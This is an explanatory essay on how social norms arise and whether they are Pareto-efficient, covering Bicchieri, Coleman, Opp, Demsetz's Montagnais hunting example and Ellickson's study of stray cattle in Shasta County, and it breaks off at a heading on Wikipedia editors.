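# How social norms get their content, and whether they are efficient

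## What is a social norm, and when is one Pareto-efficient?

A social norm is an informal rule about what members of a group should or should not do. The members uphold it at least partly by approving of people who follow it and disapproving of people who break it. Examples include queuing, tipping, returning favours, duelling and the blood feud. Sociologists and anthropologists have written about norms since the late nineteenth century, mostly to explain how societies keep order. Economists and game theorists took up the subject later, because people cooperate more than theories of self-interested choice can easily explain.

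Scholars disagree about whether norms benefit the groups that have them. Part of the disagreement is factual, but much of it comes from using the words "norm" and "efficient" loosely. Economists usually mean Pareto efficiency. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and an arrangement is Pareto-efficient if no feasible alternative would be a Pareto improvement.

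### Two definitions, and an account built on expectations

In their introduction to the volume *Social Norms* (2001), the sociologists Michael Hechter and Karl-Dieter Opp found that its contributors used two definitions. Under the first, a norm carries an "ought": people believe that they should act in a certain way whatever the consequences for themselves. A man who fought a duel, for example, was ready to die for his honour. Under the second, a norm is only a regularity that people have come to expect, and breaking it has bad consequences. Police officers expect respectful behaviour from someone they stop, and they may use force if that person runs away or reaches for a pocket, whether or not anyone thinks that running away is wrong.

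Hechter and Opp conclude that "oughtness" norms control behaviour better than mere regularities, because someone who has internalised an "ought" feels guilt or shame even when nobody is watching. The regularity definition also covers behaviour that hardly anyone would call a social norm. For example, people regularly hand over their wallets to armed robbers, and refusing is dangerous.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, keeps the "ought" but locates it in what people believe about one another. Take a rule, a population, and a type of situation in which people's interests partly conflict but all could gain. The rule is a social norm in that population if enough people meet two conditions:

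- They know that the rule exists and applies to situations of this type.
- They prefer to follow it, provided they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people also need to believe that others may punish or reward them.

How many is "enough" varies from person to person. The preference is conditional, so people who lose the expectations also lose the wish to comply. A norm can therefore exist without anybody practising it. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, a starving people of hunter-gatherers. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and put them in debt, and they hunted alone to avoid having to share. Nobody broke the rule of reciprocity or was seen following it, but their behaviour makes sense only if the rule existed.

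On the 2013 account by Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), a norm exists only if a significant proportion of the group personally hold the relevant attitude and a significant proportion know this. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2026), in *What are social norms?*, reject attitudes as the basis of norms. They argue that a norm comes from communication in which people express support for a rule, much as a contract comes from signing and not from the signatories' private wishes. Their 2025 draft gives the example of the London Underground, where passengers stand on the right of the escalator and make "tutting" noises at anyone who blocks the left.

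These accounts disagree about rules that people follow in public and dislike in private. Bicchieri can count such a rule as a norm, since each person need only think that the others demand it. Dietrich and Spiekermann seem able to count it too, because people can express support they do not feel. Brennan and his co-authors would have trouble counting it if hardly anyone sincerely accepted the rule. A definition should not settle whether harmful norms exist, which is a reason to prefer an account that requires only outward approval and disapproval.

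### Laws, habits and conventions

Laws differ from social norms mainly in who makes and enforces them. Legislators write laws down and attach set penalties. In *Social Norms and Economic Theory* (1989), Jon Elster adds that specialists enforce the law out of self-interest, because they would otherwise lose their jobs, while ordinary members of the community enforce social norms, and not always for their own benefit.

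A habit can be as widespread as a norm without depending on other people's expectations. Bicchieri would keep brushing her teeth if everyone else stopped, but she would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her colleagues to go by seniority.

Conventions are harder to separate from norms. A convention is a shared regularity that each person wants to follow as long as the others do, such as driving on one side of the road, so self-interest is enough to sustain it. With a norm of honesty or fair division, by contrast, knowing that everyone else complies may make cheating more attractive. But in Bicchieri's view, a convention is likely to become a full social norm when breaking it harms others. Traders on a stock exchange floor need not care if one of them invents private hand signals and loses a sale, but a driver who invents private traffic rules may kill somebody,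 and other people blame the driver for it.

### Externalities, sanctions and two games

The harm the reckless driver does is an externality, an effect, good or bad, that one person's action has on others. The blame is a sanction, a reward or punishment meant to change someone's behaviour. Posner and Rasmusen (1999) list six kinds of sanction, including guilt, shame and punishments that burden whoever carries them out. The person whose behaviour a norm restricts is its target, and the person who gains from the restriction is its beneficiary. Everybody on the road is both, but when only servants or only women must obey a rule, its targets and beneficiaries may be entirely different people.

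The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a harmful externality. Two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will choose. In Bicchieri's version, the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's listed first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player 4 instead of 3 if the other person cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other person defects. So two players who care only about these payoffs both defect and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour.

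A norm of cooperation could help in two ways. If others reliably took more than 1 point from anyone who defected, cooperating would earn more points than defecting whatever the other player did. Why anyone would bother to punish is a separate problem. Bicchieri herself proposes that the norm changes what people want. A player who follows the norm and has the right expectations likes mutual cooperation best, then mutual defection, then cheating a cooperator, and being cheated least. For two such players, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection, because neither wants to be the only one cooperating. This fits a familiar result in repeated experiments, where cooperation starts high and falls steeply once some players defect.

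A norm can leave a group with more than one stable outcome, and the outcomes need not be equally good. For example, in a simple coordination game, two people each choose A or B. A person who chooses B gets 3 whatever the other does. A person who chooses A gets 4 if the other also chooses A, and 0 otherwise.

| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose A** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Choose B** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

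If both players choose A, either one who switches alone drops from 4 to 3, so A-A is a Nash equilibrium. If both choose B, either one who switches alone drops from 3 to 0, so B-B is also an equilibrium. If they choose differently, either player would gain by switching to match the other, so neither of those outcomes is stable. Only A-A is Pareto-efficient, because moving there from any other cell makes both players better off.

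The game has the same form as the stag hunt, which Brian Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001) traces to a passage in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to run after a passing hare. Choosing B is like chasing the hare, since it gives a payoff of 3 whatever the other player does. A player expects more from A only if they think the other player's chance of choosing A is above three in four, since 4 times that chance has to exceed 3.

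A player who chooses B against an A-player lowers that person's payoff by 4 points, while a player who chooses A against a B-player harms only himself. People who have settled on A therefore have a reason to blame anyone who switches to B, whereas people who have settled on B don't need blame to stay there. They may still come to disapprove of A.

Nothing in the game guarantees that players end up at A-A. The newsletter essay *Social norms: the downside* points out that economists can prove that markets with free exchange and no externalities lead self-interested people to an efficient outcome, but have no such theorem for norms.

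### Three meanings of "efficient"

People who call a norm efficient may mean that it is better than having no norm, that it is Pareto-efficient, or that it yields the greatest total welfare. On the instrumental theory, norms arise because they help people reach their goals. Hechter and Opp describe its conclusion as only that the norms that do emerge are likely to be socially beneficial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that norms restore Pareto efficiency in situations like the prisoner's dilemma. George Akerlof treated norms as efficient means to social welfare. His example was sharecropping, which raises production by giving a farm worker a reason for effort that a fixed wage does not. This is a good argument for sharecropping over wages, but it does not rule out another arrangement that landlord and worker would both prefer, such as a fixed rent with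 relief in bad years.

The A/B game shows how the first two meanings differ. If people with no shared rule chose A or B by tossing a coin, each would average 2.5. A norm of choosing B gives everyone 3, so it is better than having no norm, but it is still not Pareto-efficient. The comparison with no norm also depends on a guess about what people would do without one. Cautious players would choose B anyway, so the norm would not raise their payoffs.

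When a norm treats people unequally, it can be Pareto-efficient without maximizing total welfare. Suppose a village has two workable norms for dividing a harvest. Under the customary norm, the landlord gets 9 and the tenant gets 1. Under the alternative, the tenant works harder for a larger share, and each gets 6. The total rises from 10 to 12, but the landlord loses 3, so the change is not a Pareto improvement and the customary norm is Pareto-efficient. It would still be efficient if each would have 3 with no norm at all, even though the tenant would then be worse off under the customary norm than without one.

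Pareto efficiency is a weak test. In the prisoner's dilemma, three of the four outcomes pass it, including the two in which one player gets 4 and the other gets nothing, because any change would leave the exploiter worse off. A norm of slavery could pass for the same reason. Maximising total welfare is a stricter test, since every norm that passes it is also Pareto-efficient, but some Pareto-efficient norms fail it. However, it requires weighing one person's gains against another's losses, which many economists are reluctant to do.

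Whether the village custom is Pareto-efficient also depends on what "feasible" includes. Suppose the tenant could pay the landlord 4 after the change. The landlord would then have 10 and the tenant 2, both more than before, so the old custom would not be Pareto-efficient. But if the landlord has no reason to trust the tenant's promise to pay, that outcome isn't feasible and the custom is still efficient.

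### Can efficiency tell good norms from bad ones?

Efficiency is an attractive standard for judging another society's norms because it depends on how well the people concerned fare in their own judgment, not on an outsider's moral code. In *Evaluating Bad Norms*, the philosopher John Thrasher (2018) also wants to avoid parochial judgments of practices such as revenge and honour killing.

One objection to efficiency as a standard for norms is that nobody knows the feasible alternatives. In the A/B game a table lists them, but a society has no such list, and people may not learn, accept or enforce a norm that looks better in theory. This objection seems right, but it is a much bigger problem for people who praise norms as efficient than for people who criticise particular ones. Showing that a norm is inefficient takes only one workable alternative that helps somebody and hurts nobody, while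 showing that it is efficient would require ruling out every alternative, including those nobody has thought of.

Another objection is that there may be no Pareto-improving path from the existing norm to the better one. Suppose the members of a large group meet in random pairs and all choose B. If they switch to A one at a time, each person who switches earns less than 3 on average until more than three quarters of the others have switched too. Everyone gains in the end, but those who switch early lose at first, and those who wait lose nothing by waiting. Bicchieri makes a similar point about Corsican men who follow norms of revenge because they fear the consequences of refusing. Whoever rebels first may suffer badly, although everyone benefits once the norm is gone.

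B-B is inefficient even if the group has no painless way to leave it, at least as long as "feasible" refers to arrangements that a group could sustain once it had them. If the word covered only arrangements that the group can reach without loss to anyone along the way, many norms that everybody would be glad to lose would count as efficient, and the term would be of little use. It seems better to say separately that B is worse than A and that leaving B may involve losses.

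Thrasher rejects several evaluative standards and proposes comparing norms by how they function, calling them "better" and "worse" instead of "good" and "bad". This approach can still include Pareto comparison, which asks whether one of two norms that a group could sustain leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. In a laboratory, that question has an exact answer because the experimenter sets the payoffs. When one norm is better for some people and worse for others, Pareto comparison doesn't rank the two, and a critic has to argue openly about fairness or total welfare.

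### Why a norm arises, why it has its content, and why it lasts

Showing that a norm is efficient does not explain why people have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Elster, who argues that the purpose a norm serves is usually not the reason it emerged. Footbinding in China, which Bicchieri discusses, began, spread and lasted for different reasons. It may have begun with a dancer at the palace of a Southern T'ang emperor, or with slave traders who wanted to restrain women. It spread to all but the lowest classes as a sign of gentility and modesty. It lasted because a family that refused to bind its daughters' feet could not find them husbands, whether or not the family knew how the practice began.

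The content of the norm needs its own explanation. A demand for some sign of gentility does not explain why the sign was bound feet, since other signs could have served. Likewise, the players' need to coordinate in the A/B game explains why they settle on one option, but not which one. A group that started with B by accident can keep choosing it long after everyone has forgotten the accident, because each member still expects the others to choose B.

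## Why would a group's need for a norm bring one about?

A group can badly need a rule and still not have one. Instrumental theorists nevertheless hold that most norms arise because people need them and create them to prevent harmful externalities or encourage helpful ones. Hechter and Opp call this view almost canonical among rational-choice theorists, who explain social life by individuals' pursuit of their own goals. To judge the view, we have to know how a need could turn into a rule.

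### Demsetz and the fur trade

An early and influential version comes from the economist Harold Demsetz, who argued in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967) that property rights develop when the gains from internalising an externality exceed the costs. Internalising an externality means making its effects count in the decisions of the people who cause it. Property rights are not quite the same as social norms, but Demsetz saw them in customs and mores as well as in law, and he described an owner as someone who has his fellows' consent to act in particular ways.

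His main example is hunting among the Montagnais, an indigenous people of the forests around Quebec. He took the facts from the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock. When anyone may hunt anywhere, each successful hunt leaves fewer animals for the next hunter, and nobody gains by sparing an animal that someone else will kill. Before the fur trade, the Montagnais hunted for food and for the few furs their families needed. Overhunting was an externality, but it was too small to be worth preventing. Leacock found no evidence of private hunting land in the account of a Jesuit who spent the winter of 1633–34 with them. Then the trade raised the value of furs, and people hunted much more. By the early eighteenth century, bands near Quebec were taking temporary plots about two leagues square for their exclusive use. An account from 1723 describes hunters marking trees with their crests to show where their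 grounds lay, and by the middle of the century the allotments were fairly stable.

Hunters also marked beaver houses as their own, but a starving man could kill and eat another man's beaver if he left the fur and the tail. The rule protected the fur, which the trade had made valuable, and let a starving man have the meat, as we would expect if the trade had produced the rule.

Demsetz could also explain why similar rights did not develop on the southwestern plains. The animals there had little commercial value before Europeans brought cattle. Unlike forest animals, which keep to small territories, they also wandered so widely that boundaries would not have been worth maintaining.

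Demsetz took no position on whether people make such adjustments on purpose. He thought that in Western societies they came mostly from gradual changes in mores and court precedents, partly by hit and miss, and that the useful ones would last in a society that cared about efficiency. But the hunters still had to mark the trees, respect one another's marks and drive off trespassers, and the shared benefit of territories does not explain why each hunter took the trouble. In the fur trade, a family with its own territory kept the animals it had spared, so it had a private reason to retaliate against trespassers. With many of the other harms that norms restrain, most of the benefit of enforcement goes to other people. Smoke in a crowded room bothers everyone a little, so whoever gets the smoker to stop mostly helps the others.

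### Coleman's two conditions

The sociologist James Coleman objected in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990) that many social theorists start from norms and treat people as mere products of them. He started from individuals with their own interests, and asked separately what makes them want a norm and what enables them to get one. One chapter covers the demand for norms and another covers their "realization", by which he meant that a norm exists and people back it with sanctions.

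*Externalities, Social Networks and the Emergence of Norms* (Opp, 2018) sets out the argument that a demand for a norm arises when an action has similar externalities for a number of people and they cannot easily buy control of it. The externality can be a benefit, as when a householder clears snow from the pavement and passers-by want to encourage him, but Coleman mostly discussed harms. If non-smokers could pay smokers to stop, they would not need a norm. In practice people frown on such payments. Opp adds that the payments would invite abuse, since anyone could light a cigarette to collect money for putting it out. Demsetz described a similar obstacle. On land that everyone may use, a farmer could pay an engineer not to build a dam, but the engineer could not promise that no other engineer would build it.

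Wanting a norm is not enough to create one. Coleman argued that social ties help people meet this demand, because those who suffer from an action can act together against whoever does it if they know one another. *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (Coleman 1988) had already described such a group. A wholesale diamond merchant in New York would hand another merchant a bag of stones to examine in private, with no formal insurance against a swap. The merchants belonged to a Jewish community in Brooklyn whose members often married one another and went to the same synagogues. A merchant who stole would have lost family, religious and community ties.

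The diamond trade is an especially favourable case because its ties connect everyone who might cheat with everyone who might suffer from it. Coleman's condition requires ties only among the beneficiaries of a norm. Opp points out that a network should work better if it also includes the norm's targets, since the beneficiaries can then sanction them more easily.

### A group of ten

Coleman needed social ties in his theory because punishing is itself a service to other people. Suppose one member of a group of ten can gain 3 by doing something that makes each of the other nine lose 1. Any one of the nine can stop him, but whoever does so loses 2.

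| | Nobody stops him | One person stops him |
|---|---|---|
| **The actor** | +3 | 0 |
| **The punisher** | −1 | −2 |
| **Each of the other eight** | −1 | 0 |
| **Whole group** | −6 | −2 |

The group is 4 better off if someone stops him. But whoever does so gains 1 and loses 2, which leaves her 1 worse off, while the other eight gain 1 each without doing anything. Each of the nine would therefore rather someone else did it, and if they care only about these payoffs, nobody does. Getting someone to step in is called the second-order free-rider problem, because it arises from trying to solve the first-order problem of getting people to refrain from the harmful act.

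Paying the actor to stop has the same problem. He would want at least 3, and no one person would pay more than 1. If the nine paid 1/3 each, they would all be better off, but each would prefer to let the others pay.

Stopping the actor is not a Pareto improvement, since he loses 3. But if all ten people do the same thing, each gains 3 from their own act and loses 9 from the others' acts, a net loss of 6. If nobody did it, each would have 0, so an effective norm against the act would make all ten better off. They could still fail to get one because nobody wanted to enforce it.

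Social ties can make punishing worthwhile. The punisher comes out ahead if the other eight reward her with something worth more than 1 in total, or an eighth each, and each of them has gained 1 from the punishment. Thanks and respect may be enough. In *Testing Coleman's Social-Norm Enforcement Mechanism*, Piskorski and Gorbatâi (2017) describe Coleman's mechanism, in which dense networks give people opportunities to reward those who punish violators, so people punish more often and violations become rarer. Krugljakov and Strobel (2012), in *Social Closure and Social Norms*, add that people with social ties can share the cost of enforcement. If the nine split the cost of 2 equally, each bears about 0.22 to avoid a loss of 1.

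People can also leave it to others to reward punishers, so this answer doesn't remove the free-rider problem. But the problem becomes much smaller, since thanking someone is far easier than confronting someone. The sociologist Christine Horne built her theory of enforcement around such rewards.

People may also punish those who fail to punish. Mathew (2017) studied the Turkana of Kenya, who rely on informal punishment by peers to get men to take part in dangerous wars with other ethnic groups. When she gave people hypothetical cases, they wanted to punish those who left the punishing to others, as well as those who punished irresponsibly. Such norms about sanctioning are called metanorms. Her experiments measured how people felt about these cases, which takes no effort or risk. But Opp also thinks that Coleman's theory needs sanctions against people who sanction badly or not at all.

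Getting people to enforce a rule may even be easier than getting them to obey it. In *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, Heckathorn (1989) compared the two and found that cooperation in sanctioning was surprisingly robust. In the group of ten, a person loses 3 by giving up the act but only 2 by stopping someone else. People may therefore be more willing to press others to behave well than to behave well themselves. Heckathorn concluded that this hypocrisy may help collective action start and continue.

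The example also assumes that each punishment stops only one act. If one reprimand stopped someone who would otherwise have offended three times, the punisher would give up 2 to avoid losing 3, and would need no reward. So people who expect to meet again have a reason to enforce a rule even if they are not friends.

The harm also doesn't have to be similar for everyone, although Coleman's first condition requires it to be. If eight people each lose 0.75 and the ninth loses 3, the total is still 9, but the ninth person gains by stopping the actor even without help. Opp suggests that Coleman may have required similar externalities because he thought a joint interest arises only when many people suffer. Widespread harm could explain why many people want the norm, but one badly affected person may be more useful for enforcing it than many who are slightly affected.

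### Needs, plans and unplanned norms

The idea behind these theories is that norms emerge if they help achieve the goals of a group of people. Opp calls this the instrumentality proposition. He argues that many theories of norms that seem different share it and differ mainly in their terminology. He distinguishes a functionalist version from versions that start with individuals.

In the functionalist account, a group's need for a norm is enough to explain why the norm exists. Ullmann-Margalit's argument about the prisoner's dilemma is an example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that the situation itself generates the norm that solves it. The psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley reasoned similarly about two people who repeatedly have to agree on one of two options when each prefers a different one. The two could threaten and bargain every time, but a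 rule of taking turns requires less effort, so Thibaut and Kelley thought the rule would emerge.

Opp considers the functionalist version problematic. In the group of ten, for example, punishment would bring the group a gain of 4, yet nobody has a reason to punish. Coleman reported in 1988 that the sociologist Mark Granovetter had made the same complaint about economists who explain an institution merely by what it does for the economy. Explaining a norm by its benefit to the group is less misleading when the group is two people, because each gets a large share of the benefit of agreeing on a rule.

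The individualist versions avoid this mistake by explaining norms through what people do. People may create a norm deliberately because it serves their goals, as when neighbours meet and agree on quiet hours. The norm is then a public good, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they helped provide it. Its founders therefore face their own free-rider problem, since each neighbour would rather someone else called the meeting. Coleman's theory concerns norms created deliberately. He wrote that those who start or maintain a norm see themselves as benefiting when others observe it. Opp notes that Coleman did not ask whether externalities could also produce unplanned norms.

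Opp's example of an unplanned norm is the rule against smoking near other people. A non-smoker asks the man at the next table to put out his cigarette because she wants clean air while she eats, not because she is trying to create a general rule. Thousands of others make similar requests for their own reasons. Smokers learn to expect complaints, and a general norm often results.

This route largely avoids the second-order free-rider problem, because each person who complains gets clean air for herself. It works only if complaining bothers her less than the smoke does. In the group of ten, someone who could stop the actor at a loss of 0.5 instead of 2 would do it for her own sake. Unplanned norms should therefore be more common where speaking up is easy and people feel the harm at once, and rarer where the damage comes years later or spreads thinly over a whole city.

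Opp's explanation still does not show how annoyance turns into disapproval. Frequent complaints give a smoker a reason to put out his cigarette, but they do not by themselves make anyone believe that smoking near others is wrong, and Opp defines norms by that kind of "ought". People may find it natural to condemn what they keep objecting to, but that is a psychological assumption and does not follow from their interest in clean air.

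In *When Do Norms Emerge by Human Design*, Opp (2002) tested some of his ideas about smoking with a factorial survey, in which respondents judge invented situations whose details the researcher varies. The externality from smoking strongly affected whether people accepted a no-smoking norm and whether they sanctioned smokers. Involvement in networks of non-smokers had no effect on sanctioning and only a minor effect on accepting the norm. These results support the emphasis on externalities but not on social ties. They make sense if people object to smoke for their own comfort, because then they don't need allies. However, answers about invented situations are weak evidence of how the norm first arose.

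Experience in Norway suggests that the demand for a norm also depends on what people are used to. *On Social Norms* (Nyborg and Rege, 2003) models a society in which smokers weigh the inconvenience of being considerate against non-smokers' approval. The less used non-smokers are to breathing smoke, the more strongly they disapprove of it. If nobody is considerate, non-smokers are used to smoke and complain little, so smokers have little reason to change. A law against smoking in some places can make non-smokers less used to smoke, and their stronger disapproval then leads many smokers to be considerate even where the law does not apply. Nyborg and Rege report that Norwegian norms changed after amendments to the smoking law.

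In their model, smoke is a nuisance both before and after the law, but most smokers hold back only after it. So the same externality can exist with or without a norm against it. This makes it hard to explain the norm by the harm alone, because part of the demand for the norm comes from having lived under a rule.

### Tolerated harms, close friends and torn trousers

Opp admires Coleman's theory but thinks it needs several changes. First, people put up with many externalities, so Opp proposes that a demand for a norm arises only when externalities pass a certain threshold. Train passengers, for example, tolerate crying children and ringing phones unless the noise is very loud or frequent. Some rules even require tolerance. Germany's Federal Court of Justice allows people to practise the trumpet at home to some extent.

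This sounds like Demsetz's condition that the gains must exceed the costs, but one condition can be met without the other. If an action harms each of a thousand people by 0.1, the total harm is 100, and a norm that cost 20 to maintain would be well worth having. Yet no one loses enough to care. If the threshold depends on how much each individual suffers, as Opp's examples suggest, large groups will lack many norms that would benefit them.

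Opp also objects that Coleman explains sanctions but not norms. In Coleman's scheme, social ties lead people to sanction a harmful act, and the sanctions reduce the harm, but nobody has to believe that the act is wrong. People might punish first and come to believe in the rule later, they might punish because they already believe in it, or their ties might produce both the belief and the punishment. Opp leaves it to future research to determine which is right. A theory of when people punish is still useful, but it does not yet explain why they believe that others ought to follow the rule.

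Close ties can also work against enforcement. Most people would hesitate to punish a close friend as severely as a stranger. Opp suspects that sanctioning rises as relationships become closer, then falls. Friends may even reward one another for staying out of a common effort that is dangerous or hopeless. When people expect the police to crush a demonstration, for example, their friends are likely to tell them to stay at home. These conjectures are plausible and suggest that the content of a group's norms depends on what friends think it reasonable to ask of each other. In an earlier chapter, which Hechter and Opp summarise, Opp argued that networks promote norms of political protest only through the rewards that often come with them. Data from a panel study in East Germany in 1993 and 1996 confirmed many of his propositions.

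Finally, Opp thinks that some norms regulate no externality at all. He mentions table manners, group slang, fashion, and the polite habit of taking the smaller piece of pie. The pie is a poor example, because taking the larger piece leaves less for someone else. Fashion is a better one. People once despised torn trousers and later expected them in some circles, although what people wore did not harm anyone else. In such cases, Opp says, the lower classes may be imitating the higher ones, or firms may be promoting a new style to make money. He therefore limits Coleman's theory to cases with externalities.

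Opp (2026), in *How to integrate theories of norm emergence*, widens his theory again by combining it with that of Robert Ellickson, a legal scholar who studied how neighbours settle disputes without the law. In the combined theory, norms can also arise as signals of a group's distinctiveness and its members' commitment, as in Opp's example of the Hells Angels motorcycle club. A strict or strange rule can signal commitment because people who care little about the group are unlikely to follow it. The norm of objectivity in American journalism may have a similar source. In Hechter and Opp's volume, Michael Schudson traces it partly to journalists' wish to distinguish themselves from public relations agents.

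Opp takes from Ellickson several steps between close relationships and norms, including cooperation and transaction costs (the costs of making and keeping agreements). Coleman had linked close relationships directly to sanctions. Opp also adds "overarching norms" as a condition. For example, a general rule that neighbours should cooperate could make it easier for them to work out particular rules about fences or stray cattle. This addition is sensible, but it means the theory explains some norms by older ones, whose origin also needs explaining.

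### How far the conclusion follows

Instrumental theorists claim only that the norms that do appear are likely to be beneficial, so a useful norm that fails to appear is not evidence against their claim. The second-order free-rider problem is even a reason to expect many useful norms to be missing. Harmful norms that are common and lasting would be evidence against the claim, which is why critics such as Elster point to duels and feuds.

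However, even the modest claim does not follow from Coleman's two conditions. If the act in the group of ten gave the actor 12 instead of 3, the nine others would still lose 1 each, so they would still want a norm against it. They could get one if they were close enough to reward a punisher and stopping the actor still cost 2. But the norm would then prevent a gain of 12 and losses totaling 9, at a cost of 2, leaving the group 5 worse off than without it.

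If the ten could bargain freely, the actor would pay the others to let him continue. He could give each of them 1.1 and keep 2.1. But Coleman's theory applies where such deals are too difficult to make. That difficulty makes people want a norm, but it also prevents the actor from showing, through the payment he would offer, that he loses more from the norm than the others gain. Whether the norm is good for the whole group depends partly on what its targets lose, which its beneficiaries have no reason to count.

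Adding signals of commitment to the theory weakens the conclusion further. A rule that helps a club tell loyal members from casual ones may burden the members and frighten everyone else. Including such signals also makes the theory harder to test, because almost any norm serves someone's goal. To test it, a researcher would have to say in advance whose goals should produce a norm and what the norm should require.

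## Do real groups get the norms they need?

To test the instrumental theory, one could find a group with a recurring problem and compare the rule its members live by with other rules they might have had. The economist Ronald Coase described a suitable problem in 1960, in which a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's crops. Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the law on who pays for the damage would not affect how many cattle the rancher kept or what fences he built, because the neighbours would make whatever deal was best for both. *Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson 1986) reports a field study of such neighbours in Shasta County, at the northern end of California's Central Valley.

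### Stray cattle in Shasta County

The county suited him because its law varied from place to place. Most of its rural land was "open range", where a cattle owner did not have to pay if his animals wandered onto a neighbour's unfenced land. In "closed range" he had to pay even if he had been careful. The county's elected supervisors could close the range in any area. They closed 56 square miles around the hamlet of Round Mountain in 1973, but refused to close the range at nearby Oak Run in 1982.

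Ellickson did 73 interviews, most of them in the summer of 1982. He spoke to 28 landowners: eleven ranchers, four farmers and thirteen owners of "ranchettes", small plots that mostly belonged to retired people and migrants from the cities. The other interviews were with officials, lawyers, insurance adjusters and other people who dealt with stray cattle. All 28 landowners had found someone else's animals on their land at least once. Usually they lost only some grass, but one man lost the windows of his half-built house.

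Nobody Ellickson met had a complete working knowledge of the law. Of the 25 landowners he asked, 21 knew which kind of range they lived in, probably because of the recent political fights. But they thought a cattle owner in open range never had to pay, when he was liable if he deliberately drove his herd onto someone's land or if it broke through a proper fence. The lawyers and insurance adjusters knew even less about where the boundaries lay, and they wrongly assumed that an owner in closed range had to pay only if he had been negligent.

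The residents had a norm that owners should keep their animals off other people's land, whether the range was open or closed. One rancher told Ellickson that it "isn't right" to get free pasture at a neighbour's expense. When cattle got out, whoever found them telephoned the owner, who took the call as a favour rather than a complaint. A good neighbour then fetched the animals quickly, apologised and thanked the caller.

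Another norm was that people should put up with minor damage. A rancher who found a stray in his herd often kept it until his next round-up, which might be months away. The feed could be worth as much as $100, yet the largest ranchers said they had never charged or been charged for it.

This might suit everyone. Suppose two ranchers' herds each eat $20 worth of the other's grass five times a year. If both ranchers pay for the damage, each hands over $100 and gets $100 back, and they have to settle ten claims. If neither pays, they end up in the same position without the trouble. But then neither gains by spending $60 on a fence repair that would save the other $100, so tolerance works well only if something else makes people look after their fences.

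In Shasta County, part of the answer was that neighbours kept rough mental accounts of who owed whom. They dealt with one another over water, controlled burning, fence repairs and the volunteer fire brigade, and they expected to do so for years. A farmer who often lost hay to a rancher's cattle might not mind if he owed the rancher something over water. Some people even liked to be owed. When cattle belonging to Frank Ellis, a large-scale rancher, ate $300 to $500 worth of Larry Brennan's hay, Ellis offered to replace it (the residents' names are pseudonyms). Brennan refused, partly because he thought he would have more influence over Ellis if Ellis owed him.

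People who let their debts mount up faced a series of penalties. Gossip came first and was usually enough, since families who had lived there for generations cared about their reputations. If gossip failed, a victim might drive the offender's cattle somewhere very inconvenient or threaten to kill them. Killing them was a crime, but six landowners volunteered that they had threatened it, and Ellickson learned the names of two people who had shot trespassing cattle. One rancher said he had castrated a neighbour's bull after a law enforcement official promised to ignore it.

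Ranchette owners sometimes took the more serious step of complaining to a county official, but established ranchers avoided it. The next step was to demand money, and the last was to sue. In most years nobody in the county sued over trespassing livestock. Ellickson found only two disputes in the area in which a victim had consulted a lawyer, and other residents called the people involved "bad apples" and "odd ducks".

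Changing the law therefore made no difference, as Coase predicted, but for the opposite reason. Neighbours ignored the law because it was too much trouble to learn and use.

### Ellickson's hypothesis and its limits

Ellickson suspected that the norms of Shasta County made its residents as wealthy as possible overall. He stated the idea more exactly in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms* (1989), a study of the rules whalers used to settle who owned a whale. He proposed that people in a close-knit group tend to develop wealth-maximising norms for ordinary problems. A group is close-knit if its members have continuing relationships that give each of them enough power and information to exercise informal control. A norm is wealth-maximising if it minimises the sum of members' costs of making and enforcing arrangements and the gains they miss by failing to cooperate. In his 1991 book *Order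 without Law*, Ellickson wrote of "welfare" instead of wealth.

The hypothesis does not cover strangers, or rare or momentous decisions. It also concerns only members' welfare, and Ellickson acknowledged that the whalers' norms may have harmed outsiders more than they benefited the whalers. It does not imply that every member gains, though this was a fairly small problem in Shasta County because most residents expected to be on both sides of a trespass at one time or another.

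Within the county, the norms seemed weaker where ties were weaker, as the hypothesis predicts. Some "traditionalist" ranchers let their herds roam unfenced mountain forest in summer. They had fewer dealings with the people whose land their cattle reached, and they were less careful to be good neighbours. But traditionalists also tended to be poorer, and they might need 300 acres of forest for each cow and calf, which made fencing far too expensive. They might have failed to protect their neighbours' gardens even if they had known the neighbours well.

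Frank Ellis is a clearer example of gossip having no effect on someone who does not care what the neighbours think. The ranchette owners complained to the county Cattlemen's Association, whose president said that informal pressure would not work on a man who hadn't been there all that long. Ellis did build three miles of fence, but only after a county supervisor threatened to support closing the range. When his banks seized his cattle and he left the county, he had his men destroy the fence.

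Ellickson acknowledges that his sample was small and not random, and that some people may have embellished their stories. He checked what they told him against court files and aerial photographs, so his main finding, that neighbours followed norms and ignored the law, seems secure. His claim that the norms maximised wealth is much less secure, because he did not estimate what the residents spent on fences or lost to cattle, or what they would have spent and lost under a different norm.

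Some of what he saw looks wasteful. A yearling sold for about $375 in 1982, so shooting one over a few dollars' worth of grass destroyed far more than it protected. A threat to shoot wastes almost nothing if it always works, but these threats sometimes failed.

Ellickson also arrived long after the norms had formed. Residents may have kept their cattle in because their parents had taught them to, or because they admired the old ranching way of life, as he says even the ranchette owners did. The norm could still be useful if either explanation is right, but we would also expect people to keep following it where it is not useful. His study includes no such case.

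### Wikipedia editors and thirty-three nations

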